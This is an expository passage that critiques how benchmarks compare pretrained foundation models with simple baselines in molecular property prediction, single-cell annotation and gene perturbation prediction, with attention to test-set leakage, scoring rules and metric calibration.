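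Supplementary Note 2b instead reports the networks' results averaged over the last three epochs, without using the held-out scores to choose a checkpoint. The classical scores stay the same, and the networks' share of first places falls. Classical models replace networks in first place on hERG (a heart channel that drugs should not block), DRD2 (a brain receptor) and PXR (a receptor that affects how quickly the body breaks drugs down).

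An earlier version of the paper suggests how large such a shift can be. Its classical scores are almost identical to the current ones on the drug-processing and toxicity endpoints, which make up 138 of the 156 comparisons. The tuberculosis and malaria data changed between versions. Classical models won 101 of those 138 comparisons in the earlier version and 62 in the current one, while wins for pretrained sequence models rose from 12 to 43. In the earlier version, classical models also led on hERG and DRD2 under all three splits, which fits the results in Note 2b. The epoch rule is therefore a plausible cause of much of the change, though Guo and Ding may also have trained the networks differently.

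The change was largest under the hardest split. Classical wins on these endpoints fell from 42 to 33 under the random split, from 31 to 20 under the scaffold split, and from 28 to 9 under the structure-separated split. The epoch rule would explain this pattern. A chemist about to screen unfamiliar molecules can only validate on familiar ones, and the best epoch for those may not be the best for the new ones. Choosing the epoch on the test part gives the network information about the new molecules that the chemist would not have, so the 21.2% for classical models under the structure-separated split is probably too low.

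However, results from the last three epochs may understate a network's performance, because it may have overfitted by then. A competent user with a validation set would have stopped training earlier. A properly validated comparison would probably give results between those of the two checkpoint rules.

### Sixteen chances against three

The other scoring choice favours the classical models. Each family's score on a task is that of its best member, again chosen using the held-out data. There are sixteen classical models, four graph networks and three sequence models. Even if all the models were equally good, the highest of sixteen noisy scores would usually be higher than the highest of three.

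The effect is visible in the structure-separated results, where a classical model has the highest PR-AUC on 8 of the 23 yes-or-no endpoints. The best model is ExtraTrees with MACCS keys for liver injury, a random forest with ECFP6 for EGFR, and ExtraTrees with ECFP4 for tuberculosis. Someone who used ExtraTrees with RDKit descriptors for every endpoint would have come first on only four of those eight.

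Part of this advantage is legitimate, because fingerprints take little compute and a competent user would try several and pick one on validation data. But this user would sometimes pick the wrong one, and scoring by the best fingerprint leaves out those mistakes.

Comparing one fixed model from each side removes this bias, but not the bias from the choice of epoch. Under the structure-separated split, ExtraTrees with RDKit descriptors has a higher PR-AUC than MoLFormer on 8 of the 12 assays from Tox21, a public collection of toxicity tests. MoLFormer has the higher PR-AUC on all six yes-or-no endpoints about drug processing and biological activity, though by less than 0.01 on two of them. Both models are strong members of their families, so choosing them still involves some hindsight. The results suggest that the type of endpoint matters more than a single ranking of families would imply.

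### What first places leave out

A first place counts the same whether the margin is large or tiny. Under the structure-separated split, MoLFormer narrowly beats the best classical model on hERG inhibition, with a PR-AUC of 0.719 against 0.714, and on permeability through a layer of gut cells, with a mean error of 0.399 against 0.401. Each counts as one win, as does its result on lipophilicity (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat), where it cuts the mean error from 0.626 to 0.509.

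The averages are much closer than the win counts. On toxicity under the structure-separated split, classical models win only 8 of 34 comparisons, but the best classical model has the highest average PR-AUC, at 0.442 compared with 0.438 for graph networks and 0.437 for sequence models. On the three bioactivity endpoints, the classical family wins two of six comparisons and again has the highest average, at 0.737 compared with 0.722 and 0.723. The networks clearly lead only on the drug-processing endpoints, where the average is 0.816 for graph networks, 0.804 for sequence models and 0.779 for classical models.

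One reason for the mismatch is that the counts combine two metrics that rank the models differently. Under the structure-separated split, classical models come first on 8 of the 23 yes-or-no endpoints by PR-AUC, the same number as the pretrained sequence models, but on only 2 by AUROC. Many of the toxicity datasets have few positives, so PR-AUC depends heavily on how many of the top-ranked molecules are real positives. That matters most when a laboratory can test only a small number of molecules, and for that use these results do not show that pretraining has overtaken fingerprints.

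Guo and Ding also used a paired bootstrap to check how many differences between models could be due to chance in the held-out molecules. The method resamples these molecules many times and recalculates the difference between two models each time. After a correction for the number of tests, 306 of 414 PR-AUC differences between the best members of two families were significant (73.9%). Among the leading individual models on each task, only 32 of 207 differences were significant (15.5%).

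The first figure makes the families look more distinct than they are. Half of the 414 tests compare a trained family with the language models' rules, which usually lose by a wide margin. If all 207 of those were significant, then only 99 of the 207 tests between trained families, about 48%, would be. The bootstrap also starts from models and epochs already chosen for their held-out scores, and resampling the same molecules cannot remove that advantage. The lower figure for individual models means that which model ranks first in a column is often close to arbitrary.

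The same problem occurs outside chemistry. *OmicsGBench* (2026) compared graph networks with simpler models on six datasets of biological measurements. When each model used the configuration that scored best on validation data, a graph network came first on three datasets. When the researchers averaged the predictions of each graph network's ten best configurations, a graph network came first on five, but never by more than 0.03 in F1 score. They did not average predictions in this way for two of the simpler baselines, a support vector machine and a regularised linear model.

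Counting first places also doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are accurate. If a model gives a hundred molecules a 30% chance of being toxic, about thirty of them should turn out to be toxic. On the toxicity endpoints, the median gap between predicted and observed rates was 0.022 for the best classical models, 0.094 for graph networks and 0.142 for sequence models. The networks' training gave extra weight to the rare positives, which may explain part of the difference. A user could correct the probabilities afterwards with a validation set.

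## Identifying cell types: normalised gene counts against single-cell foundation models

Single-cell RNA sequencing produces numbers directly, whereas someone has to choose a rule for turning a molecule into numbers. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes but makes RNA copies only of the ones it is using. The method counts each gene's copies in thousands of individual cells, producing a table with one row per cell and one column for each of tens of thousands of genes. Biologists then annotate the cells, which means using the counts to identify each cell's type, such as T cell or sperm precursor.

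The simplest features are the gene counts themselves, but they need cleaning. Single-cell sequencing misses many RNA molecules (dropout), so a zero may mean that the gene was off or that its RNA was not detected. Cells from different laboratories or machines also show technical differences, known as batch effects. You can correct for these problems with simple statistics, or use a network trained on tens of millions of cells, which may have learned to tell biology from noise.

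### What the networks learn

Most single-cell foundation models are trained like language models, with genes in place of words. According to *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* (2026), Geneformer ranks a cell's genes by expression (the number of RNA copies), adjusted for each gene's abundance across the whole dataset. It then learns to predict genes hidden from the list. scGPT receives each gene with its expression level and learns to predict hidden levels. UCE represents each gene by an embedding of the protein it codes for, so the model can place cells from different species in the same embedding space.

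TranscriptFormer also works across species. Helical's *Model Card for TranscriptFormer* lists three versions, the broadest of which, TF-Metazoa, was trained on 112 million cells from twelve species, including humans, zebrafish, a sponge and yeast. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which built the model, claims in its announcement, *TranscriptFormer*, that it achieves state-of-the-art results at classifying cells, even in species absent from the training data, and at identifying cells infected with SARS-CoV-2.

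### Ranks instead of a network

In *Parameter-free representations outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) tested those claims against methods with no pretraining. Their first version, released in February 2026, used scores others had published for the foundation models. For the November revision, they ran the models themselves on the same splits as their own methods.

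Their pipeline starts by normalising each cell on its own. It ranks the cell's genes by expression and replaces each count with a z-score. If gene $g$ is at percentile $p_g$ within the cell, its new value is

$$z_g = \Phi^{-1}(p_g),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A gene at the 50th percentile gets 0, and a gene at the 84th gets 1. Any technical effect that raises or lowers all of a cell's counts together leaves the ranks unchanged, so this step removes it. (Geneformer's input uses ranks too, so part of what the pipeline does is already in one of the networks it competes with.)

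For annotation across species, they then use scTOP, a method from Mehta's group. It averages the labelled cells of each type into one profile per type and expresses a new cell as a mixture of those profiles. If the columns of a matrix $X$ are the profiles and $s$ is the new cell, the mixture weights are

$$a = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top s,$$

and the cell gets the label with the largest weight. The inverse matters because related cell types share most of their active genes, so a cell resembles several profiles at once. Suppose that profiles A and B have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, and that a new cell has a dot product of 0.9 with A and 0.8 with B. The weights are 0.72 for A and 0.22 for B, so a narrow lead becomes a clear one. The method has no settings to tune, hence the "parameter-free" in the paper's title.

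### Sperm cells from eight mammals

The cross-species test uses testis cells of seven types from eight mammals, including humans, chimpanzees, opossums and platypuses. The method labels cells from one species using labelled cells from another as the reference. The score is macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all the cell types so that rare types count as much as common ones.

TranscriptFormer's developers reported scores generally below 0.5 for transfers between humans and the other species, but much higher scores for transfers among chimpanzees, rhesus macaques and marmosets. This is odd, because chimpanzees are far more closely related to humans than to marmosets. One possible reason is a technical difference between the human dataset and the rest, of a kind that normalising each cell separately can remove. In the February version, scTOP scored higher than TranscriptFormer across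 all eight species, including on transfers involving the platypus.

In February, Souza and Mehta wrote that scTOP "significantly outperforms" the foundation models on this task. Their revision makes the weaker claim that it does so "on average". They also ran a different version of TranscriptFormer, TF-Sapiens, which was trained only on human cells. That is a questionable choice for a test of transfer between species, since TF-Metazoa is the version with the broad evolutionary training. The February comparison included TF-Metazoa only through its published scores, which scTOP beat. It is also unclear how much TF-Metazoa's extra species help. Reviewers from Arcadia Science, commenting on the model's preprint, *A Cross-Species Generative Cell Atlas Across 1.5 Billion Years of Evolution*, doubted that adding distant species brought much benefit.

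The two approaches also use different outside knowledge. scTOP needs a table of orthologs, genes in different species that descend from the same ancestral gene, to match genes between human and mouse data. Restricting the data to shared orthologs cuts the non-human datasets to about 14,000 genes, compared with 34,168 in the human one. This works among mammals but would probably work much less well between humans and sponges, where a model that represents genes by their proteins is more useful.

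Where scTOP does work, Souza and Mehta estimate that it needs between a hundred thousand and a million times fewer operations per cell than TranscriptFormer. When they embedded the testis data with TF-Sapiens, one GPU processed 20 to 45 cells per second.

### A small, consistent loss on human tissues

Tabula Sapiens 2.0 is a collection of human cells from more than two dozen tissues. The test on these cells was the only one of the three that the simple pipeline lost, and the only one in which both sides used the same kind of classifier, a logistic regression trained separately for each tissue.

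scTOP alone does badly here. Some tissues have more than 50 cell types, many of them close relatives, and one average profile per type discards too much. Dropout causes further errors. In heart tissue, scTOP labelled some smooth muscle cells as red blood cells or as monocytes, a kind of white blood cell. The smooth muscle cells formed two clusters that differed in how many genes the measurement had picked up. scTOP got most of one cluster right and most of the other wrong, so ranking the genes within each cell doesn't remove this sort of noise.

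Souza and Mehta therefore added two steps between the normalisation and the classifier. They kept the 20,000 genes whose expression varied most between cell types relative to the variation within each type. They then compressed each cell to 220 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. They fitted both steps on the training cells only, so no information leaked from the test cells. The resulting features are still simple, but they now depend on parameters fitted to the task's own data.

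In February, the pipeline averaged a macro F1 of 0.899 on the five tissues with public scores, compared with 0.910 and 0.907 for two versions of TranscriptFormer. The revision covers 330 combinations of tissue and cell type. TF-Sapiens scored higher on 294 of them, the simple pipeline on 31, and 5 were tied. The average gap was 0.027. The foundation model's advantage is thus small but very consistent, and an average alone would not show that consistency.

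The pipeline came second even though it was tuned more than the foundation models, which makes its loss more convincing. Souza and Mehta chose its numbers of genes and components by grid search, which means trying many combinations and keeping the best, but they used the foundation models as released, without fine-tuning. A laboratory without graphics processors might accept a loss of 0.027, but the result contradicts the paper's title.

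### Infected cells and local classifiers

In the COVID-19 test, a model must predict whether a cell from lung tissue is infected with SARS-CoV-2. An infected cell looks much more like a healthy cell of its own type than like an infected cell of another type, so a single boundary between healthy and infected has to work across very different cells. Souza and Mehta avoided this by grouping the cells into about 15 clusters, without using the infection labels, and then training a separate logistic regression in each cluster. In the February version, this gave a macro F1 of 0.862 across the four donors, higher than any of the foundation models they compared it with.

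With the embeddings, a single logistic regression classified all the cells, so the win may come from the local classifiers rather than the features. Training local classifiers on TranscriptFormer's embeddings as well would test this. Souza and Mehta present the clustering as a choice that simple, interpretable data make easy to see. That may be true, but users can cluster embeddings too.

Each of the three tests used a different simple pipeline, adapted to the task. This is legitimate, since a competent user would do the same, but it gives the simple methods more chances to do well than an embedding that always gets the same classifier.

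### Clustering without any labels

All of these tests provide labelled cells to learn from, but biologists exploring a new tissue often have none and look for groups of similar cells instead. Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues (2025) tested Geneformer and scGPT in this situation in *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models*. Zero-shot evaluation is stricter than the frozen evaluation described so far because there is no probe, so the embedding itself has to place cells of the same type close together.

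The comparison covered five human datasets: one from the pancreas, two of blood cells, one of immune cells from several tissues, and the original Tabula Sapiens. Only one of the three baselines is strictly hand-engineered. It keeps the 2,000 genes whose expression varies most. The other two are Harmony, which shifts principal components to remove batch effects, and scVI, a small neural network trained only on the dataset being analysed.

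Kedzierska and colleagues used the average of three standard scores to measure how well clusters matched known cell types. Overall, both foundation models did worse than all three baselines, including the plain list of variable genes. scGPT came first on one of the blood datasets but scored below both Harmony and scVI on the other four.

Harmony and scVI had the advantage of being fitted to each dataset and given its batch labels. Kedzierska and colleagues defend this as realistic, because few laboratories can fine-tune a large model but most can train a small one. Selecting variable genes needs no such training, so that baseline doesn't need this defence. If anything, leakage favoured the pretrained models. scGPT's pretraining data included Tabula Sapiens and the immune dataset, and Geneformer's included part of the pancreas data, yet neither model was consistently ahead on data it had already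 seen.

scGPT's median score was higher after pretraining than with random weights. But the version pretrained on 33 million cells from many tissues did slightly worse than the one pretrained on 10.3 million blood and bone marrow cells, even on tissues other than these.

Kedzierska and colleagues then checked whether the models had learned their pretraining task. When scGPT predicted expression levels without using its cell embedding, it gave roughly the average level for every gene and was less accurate than a rule that always predicts the mean. With the embedding, it was only slightly more accurate than that rule. Geneformer's predicted gene rankings had a median correlation of 0.56 with the true rankings. The poor embeddings may therefore result from ineffective pretraining, and a better-trained model could do better on the same objective.

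The variable genes also had the best scores for mixing cells from different batches, but this win deserves less trust than the simple method's others. In plots of the pancreas data, it was Harmony and scVI that mixed the batches well. Kedzierska and colleagues attribute the mismatch between scores and plots to computing the scores on all 2,000 dimensions. In so many noisy dimensions, most cells are about equally far apart, which can raise a distance-based score even when the batches are poorly mixed.

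### Later models and better treatment

In 2024 interviews collected in *Current opinions on large cellular models*, one of Geneformer's developers disagreed, saying that the model consistently improved predictions, both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on limited data. Part of the disagreement comes from testing the model on different tasks. *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, a 2026 paper on larger versions of Geneformer, found that the version with 316 million parameters beat fully fine-tuned alternatives without any task-specific training. But its four tasks concerned genes, such as finding the targets of a regulatory protein, rather than telling cells apart.

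Critics may also have taken the embeddings from the wrong layer. *Intermediate Layers Encode Optimal Biological Representations in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) objects that earlier benchmarks, including the one by Kedzierska and colleagues, used only the last layer, although research on language and vision has often found better embeddings in the middle layers. But choosing the layer would require some labelled data, which isn't available in a strictly zero-shot setting.

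The broadest of these comparisons is *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, in which Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 foundation models on more than 50 datasets. They report that some earlier benchmarks had implemented models incorrectly, so they ran each model with its developers' own preprocessing. Their classical baseline keeps 2,000 variable genes and reduces them to 50 principal components. They tested zero-shot clustering on 13 datasets, six of which were released after all the models, which rules out leakage on those six.

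The baseline ranked second overall, behind SCimilarity, which is a fairly plain network trained to place similar cells close together, not a transformer like scGPT or Geneformer. On a stomach dataset, SCimilarity scored 0.68 on the adjusted Rand index, the baseline scored 0.65, and the best of the other models scored about 0.57. The index measures agreement between clusters and known cell types, with 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Hou and colleagues used a 316-million-parameter Geneformer, so the larger models' success on gene tasks did not carry over to clustering cells.

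The foundation models did outperform the baseline when labels were extremely scarce. With five cell types and one labelled cell of each, the baseline, a classifier on normalised gene expression, averaged an accuracy of 0.54, and many of the models scored much higher. With five labelled cells per type, the baseline reached 0.88, and only UCE, SCimilarity, scFoundation, scGPT and LangCell still beat it consistently, by a modest margin. Most models also beat the baseline at telling tumour from other tissue in kidney and lung cancer samples when given five labels per region.

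This is the best case for pretraining in cell annotation, but the baseline was weaker than it needed to be. Hou and colleagues used the full gene expression because they considered gene selection and PCA inapplicable to so few labelled cells. But neither step needs labels. A researcher with five labelled cells usually has thousands of unlabelled ones from the same experiment and could fit the PCA to those, as Hou and colleagues did for clustering. Pretraining's lead with one label per type might shrink against that baseline.

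Foundation models also rank differently across benchmarks. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis*, a 2026 comparison of eleven models on 29 datasets, places CellFM in the top three, with scGPT and Geneformer, in a ranking that combines performance and ease of use. In tests by Hou and colleagues, CellFM was among the worst at clustering and reached 81% accuracy after fine-tuning, while most other methods reached at least 98%. The results may differ because the teams used different tasks or ran the model differently.

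### Whether the tests can separate the methods

Fine-tuning did not restore an advantage for the foundation models. The classical baseline also reached about 98% and again ranked second overall. The methods mostly misclassified the same cells, which Hou and colleagues attribute to biologically very similar cell types or uncertain labels. If so, a better representation could fix little of the remaining 2%, and near-equal scores on this task are weak evidence of which representation is better. Harder tasks, such as predicting the effect of switching off a gene, leave more room for a difference.

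Souza and Mehta have a geometric explanation for the near-ties. They compared the straight-line distance between cells with the distance along the surface on which the data lie, estimated by hopping between neighbouring cells. If the surface is flat, the two distances agree, and a linear method such as PCA loses little. The correlation between the two distances was above 0.9 for the human testis data and around 0.8 for four Tabula Sapiens tissues. For the ear it averaged only 0.55, which suggests that the surface there is not nearly flat.

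A high correlation also reflects the large distances between very different cells more than the small distances between closely related ones, and the errors are mostly among closely related cells. Of the 20 combinations of tissue and cell type on which their pipeline scored lowest, 12 involved T cells, natural killer cells or closely related types. TF-Sapiens also scored low on most of those 20.

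## Predicting the effect of switching genes on or off: averages, linear models and the choice of metric

Single-cell foundation models are also used to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run, which is harder than annotating cells. The task is to predict how a cell's expression of all its other genes will change if one gene is switched off, or two are turned up at once. Biologists can measure these changes with Perturb-seq, which uses CRISPR to raise or lower the expression of chosen genes in a pool of cells and then sequences each cell's RNA. But 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs, far more than any laboratory can test.

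*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep networks, GEARS and CPA, and found that none outperformed the simple baselines. Other researchers have since argued that the metrics caused much of this result. They are partly right, but their argument is stronger against the weakest baselines than against the strongest.

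### Adding two effects

To test predictions for pairs of genes, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used an experiment that increased the expression of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together in K562, a cancer cell line. They fine-tuned the networks on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then tested them on the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

Their two baselines are statistical rules that use no data on pairs. "No change" predicts that the cell will look like an untreated control cell. The additive baseline sums the two single effects. If $y^\varnothing$ is the average expression in control cells, and $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the averages after perturbing gene A or gene B alone, it predicts

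$$\hat{y}^{\text{add}} = y^A + y^B - y^\varnothing.$$

All values are logarithms, so adding effects here means multiplying the original RNA counts. Suppose that an experiment measures two other genes, X and Y:

| Gene measured | Control | A alone | B alone | Additive prediction | Observed with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Y | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |

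The additive baseline is exactly right about X. It is 0.8 too high for Y, where the two perturbations interact and the second adds nothing to the first. The main measure of error was the straight-line distance between prediction and observation,

$$L_2(\hat{y},y)=\sqrt{\sum_g(\hat{y}_g-y_g)^2},$$

which is 0.8 for the additive baseline here and about 1.8 for no change. In the real data, computed over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, all seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline.

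Adding the effects of single genes cannot reveal interactions, which are the main reason to test gene pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. They ranked each network's predictions by their distance from the additive prediction and checked how many of the most distant ones were real interactions. No network identified interactions better than the no-change baseline.

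The no-change baseline contains no information about interactions, but the example shows how it can still identify some of them. Its prediction differs from the additive one by 1.5 for X and 1.8 for Y, so it ranks Y, the real interaction, first. It picks out genes with large expected changes, where a combined effect could plausibly fall short of the sum. Such shortfalls made up 2.3% of all combinations, whereas only 0.6% were synergies, where the combined effect exceeds the sum. The baseline can never identify a synergy. The networks rarely predicted one, and they were usually wrong when they did.

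Part of the problem was that the networks' predictions hardly depended on which genes had been perturbed. For most measured genes, the predictions of scGPT, UCE and scBERT did not vary between perturbations, and those of GEARS and scFoundation varied much less than the real values.

A badly run network could produce the same pattern, as GraphFP did in the molecular benchmark. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reduced this risk by asking the networks' developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the researchers kept the original. They also gave UCE the true test values of the perturbed genes, which could only help it. But they mostly used default settings and limited fine-tuning to three days (five epochs for scFoundation), so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

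### Genes that nobody has perturbed

If the training data contain no perturbation of a gene, there is no single effect to add. The simplest prediction is then the average expression over all the perturbations in the training data. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also built a linear model, which describes each measured gene by a few numbers (a row of the matrix $G$) and each perturbation by a few numbers (a row of $P$). It fits a matrix $W$ that links the two:

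$$\min_W \left\lVert Y_{\text{train}} - (G W P^\top + b) \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

Each column of $Y_{\text{train}}$ holds the average expression after one perturbation, and $b$ is the mean of those columns. With $W$ set to zero, the model predicts this mean for every perturbation. $G$ comes from a ten-component PCA of the training data, and $P$ consists of the rows of $G for the perturbed genes. This assumes that genes whose expression rises and falls together across experiments also have similar effects when perturbed. The prediction for a new perturbation uses that gene's row of $G$. A small ridge penalty of 0.1 discourages large weights and keeps the fit stable.

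The tests used three datasets in which CRISPR lowered the activity of single genes, two from K562 cells and one from RPE1 cells. None of the deep networks that could be tested on this task consistently beat the linear model, or even the mean.

This model can also be used to test a representation separately from the network around it. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used the gene embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation as $G$, and an embedding from GEARS as $P$. The linear model with these embeddings did at least as well as scGPT and GEARS did with their own decoders, the parts that turn embeddings into predicted expression, so the decoders added nothing measurable. The embeddings from scGPT and scFoundation contained useful information, since the linear model beat the mean with them, but it did not consistently beat the version that took $G$ and $P$ from the training data.

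Only a linear model whose $P$ came from a separate perturbation dataset won consistently. In two of the three tests, that dataset used a different cell line. This is also a form of pretraining, though it is just a ten-component PCA. The kind of data seems to be what matters. Data from tens of millions of undisturbed cells show which genes are active together but contain little direct evidence of what happens when a gene is switched on or off.

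The original papers used easier baselines. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, Roohani, Huang and Leskovec compared GEARS on unseen single genes with CPA (which was not designed for unseen genes), a prediction of no change, and a method that spreads effects through an inferred gene network. They did not include the mean. scGPT's developers included a linear model, but according to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, its setup apparently made it predict no change for any unseen perturbation.

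Newer papers include better baselines but still omit some. *Beyond Independent Genes* (2026) compares a new network with 13 methods, including two of the linear models from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues. One of its tests uses gene pairs that are not in the training data, although each gene appears there on its own. The additive baseline applies directly to this test but is not among the 13 methods.

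### How an average can beat a better model

A common score, Pearson delta, is the correlation across genes between the predicted and observed changes from control. Perturbed cells often differ from control cells in similar ways whichever gene was perturbed, for instance because many perturbations slow a cell's growth. The effect of perturbation $p$ can be written as $\delta_p = s + u_p$, where $s$ is the shift that all perturbations share and $u_p$ is specific to $p$. Predicting the average effect gives $s$.

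Suppose that $s$ and $u_p$ vary equally across genes and are uncorrelated. Predicting $s$ for every perturbation then scores $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Suppose a network instead predicts $s$ exactly and adds estimates of $u_p$ that vary as much as the real values and have a correlation of 0.3 with them. It scores lower, at 0.65, even though its predictions contain information about each perturbation that the average lacks.

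This is a flaw in the metric, but the network's loss is also partly due to the size of its specific predictions. If they were scaled to 0.3 of their size, which is appropriate given their uncertainty, the network would score 0.74 and beat the average. A network that loses to the average may therefore have learned nothing specific, or it may have learned something specific but overestimated its size.

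Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, used ten datasets from five cell lines to test how much this shared shift matters. They compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with two averages: the "perturbed mean", which averages all the perturbed cells, and the "matching mean", which for a pair of genes averages the two single-gene profiles. The Brbic Lab, which developed Systema, reports that these simple baselines performed about as well as the published methods or better. It attributes the high scores to systematic differences between control and perturbed cells.

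When the training data include each of the two genes perturbed on its own, the matching mean predicts exactly half the change that the additive baseline predicts. Pearson delta ignores the overall size of the predicted change, so both baselines get the same score, even though the matching mean's predictions can be far from the true values.

Systema corrects for this by measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of the control cell, which removes $s$. In the example, the network's score becomes 0.3, and the average has no variation left to correlate. The correction also removes the part of a network's score that can come from just learning $s$.

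### Testing the metric before the models

Squared error has a different weakness. Most genes barely respond to any one perturbation, so a prediction close to the average is right for nearly every gene. Networks trained to minimise this error can give almost the same prediction for every perturbation, which Palla calls mode collapse in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*.

You can test whether a metric detects this by scoring two predictions whose quality you already know. The negative control is an uninformative prediction, such as the average. The positive control is a technical duplicate, made by splitting the cells that received one perturbation into two halves and using the average of one half to predict the other. Few models could be expected to do better than a repeat of the experiment. If the metric does not rank the duplicate well above the average, you cannot use it to identify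 a good model either.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 genes differ from the average by 1, the rest do not differ, and measurement noise adds a variance of 0.1 per gene in each half. The average then has an expected total squared error of 150, with 50 from the changed genes and 100 from the noise in the half it predicts. The duplicate has an expected error of 200, with 100 from the noise in each half. By this metric, the average scores better than a repeat of the experiment. On the 50 changed genes alone, the average has an error of 55 and the duplicate has an error of 10.

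*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) argued for metrics that give more weight to the genes that change, and proposed training networks with a penalty on mode collapse. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller and colleagues, 2025) then checked 13 metrics on 14 datasets, using a modified positive control (the interpolated duplicate) and a measure of calibration (the dynamic range fraction). Squared error and Pearson delta from control were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based metrics were consistently well calibrated. On the well-calibrated metrics, deep networks beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline.

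This is strong evidence against the claim that deep networks learn nothing beyond the average. It is weaker evidence against the additive baseline, which is informative because it uses real measurements of both genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had also repeated their comparison on the most strongly changed genes and got the same overall result for pairs, so noise from unresponsive genes can't fully explain that result. Better results from deep learning also don't necessarily show that pretraining on cell atlases helps. GEARS, for example, generalises to new genes with the help of Gene Ontology, a human-compiled catalogue of gene functions.

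Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, accept that systematic effects improve the mean baseline's score when the reference is the control cell. But they object that testing only the most strongly changed genes leaves out negative examples, so a model could predict large changes for genes that do not respond without lowering its score. They also find it unclear what a good baseline would be when the reference is the average perturbed cell. The measures they consider useful include the share of real interactions that a model finds, which matters directly to biologists but can be calculated only for perturbations of gene pairs.

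### A competition that optimised its own scores

In the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual competition run by the Arc Institute, teams predicted the effects of lowering the expression of genes in human embryonic stem cells. Their training data included some perturbations of the same cells. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, over 300 teams made final submissions. The fixed metrics were the average error over all genes, how well teams identified the genes that changed significantly, and "perturbation discrimination", which measures whether a predicted effect is closer to the true effect of that perturbation than to the true effects of the others.

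Almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline. The rules did not penalise scores below the baseline, so teams could ignore this metric and concentrate on the other two.

The discrimination score had a flaw that teams soon found. It used the sum of absolute differences as its distance. Take a predicted change $p_g$ for each gene, multiply it by a large number $c$, and compare it with a true effect $t_g$:

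$$\sum_g |c\,p_g - t_g| \approx c\sum_g |p_g| - \sum_g \operatorname{sign}(p_g)\,t_g .$$

The first term is the same for every true effect, so only the second affects which one is closest. Enlarging a prediction therefore makes the score depend on the predicted direction of each gene's change and not on its size. Liu, Zhang and colleagues analysed this sensitivity in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, and their team came third with a statistical method that scaled its predictions to suit the score. A rank-based metric can distinguish a good model from the average and still reward absurdly large predictions.

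Side information also helped. Chu recounts in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* that the organisers supplied the number of cells and the typical number of RNA molecules per cell for each perturbation. Both probably reflect how strongly the perturbation affected the cells, so Chu's team used them to guess how many genes would change.

The leaderboard was therefore poor evidence for any kind of model, but simple methods could compete on it. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes how a regression model reached the top of the challenge. The eventual winners, from BioMap, combined a pretrained network with two simple statistics from the training data: each gene's mean expression and how often it changed significantly. They said that purely AI-based approaches had not consistently beaten statistical baselines on two of the three metrics. Altos Labs won a separate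 prize for the best average rank on seven metrics, with a generative network pretrained on about 7 million cells. This is better evidence for deep learning than the main ranking, because exploiting one metric does little to improve an average rank across seven.

For 2026, the organisers set a harder task and used six metrics (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Teams saw only undisturbed cells from each new cell line and had to predict how those cells would respond, but they could train on any other data. Public data included closely related results for most of the answers, since 277 of the 300 genes in the final test already appeared in a screen of K562 cells.

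The leading teams used this. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top five all started from measured responses in other cell lines and adjusted them to the new one. Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. It used its own very large collection of perturbation data and statistically weighted the results of conflicting experiments. Two independent researchers came second with 0.3348, using 222 public datasets and no pretrained foundation model. Xaira came third with 0.3263. It had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but combined the model's output with measured responses and a statistical correction.

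Arc's analysis, relayed by DeepTech深科技, found that the ten best models on the validation data predicted effects that were too similar across cell lines. Their predictions for the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the measurements. The models also predicted too many changes. A real perturbation in the validation data typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, while Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze worried about this kind of error, which a metric restricted to the changed genes would not detect. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement from another cell line. That measurement is probably the baseline to beat on this task, and it is much stronger than an average.

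### What holds under both sets of metrics

Some deep networks beat the average on some metrics, so the claim that they cannot does not hold in general. The additive baseline is harder to beat, since deep networks outperform it only in some cases even on the calibrated metrics. Evidence that perturbation data are more useful than data from undisturbed cells comes from the linear model with a borrowed $P$, which Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues scored by plain error, and from the 2026 competition, which used six metrics. The competition is weaker evidence because teams differed in much more than their data.

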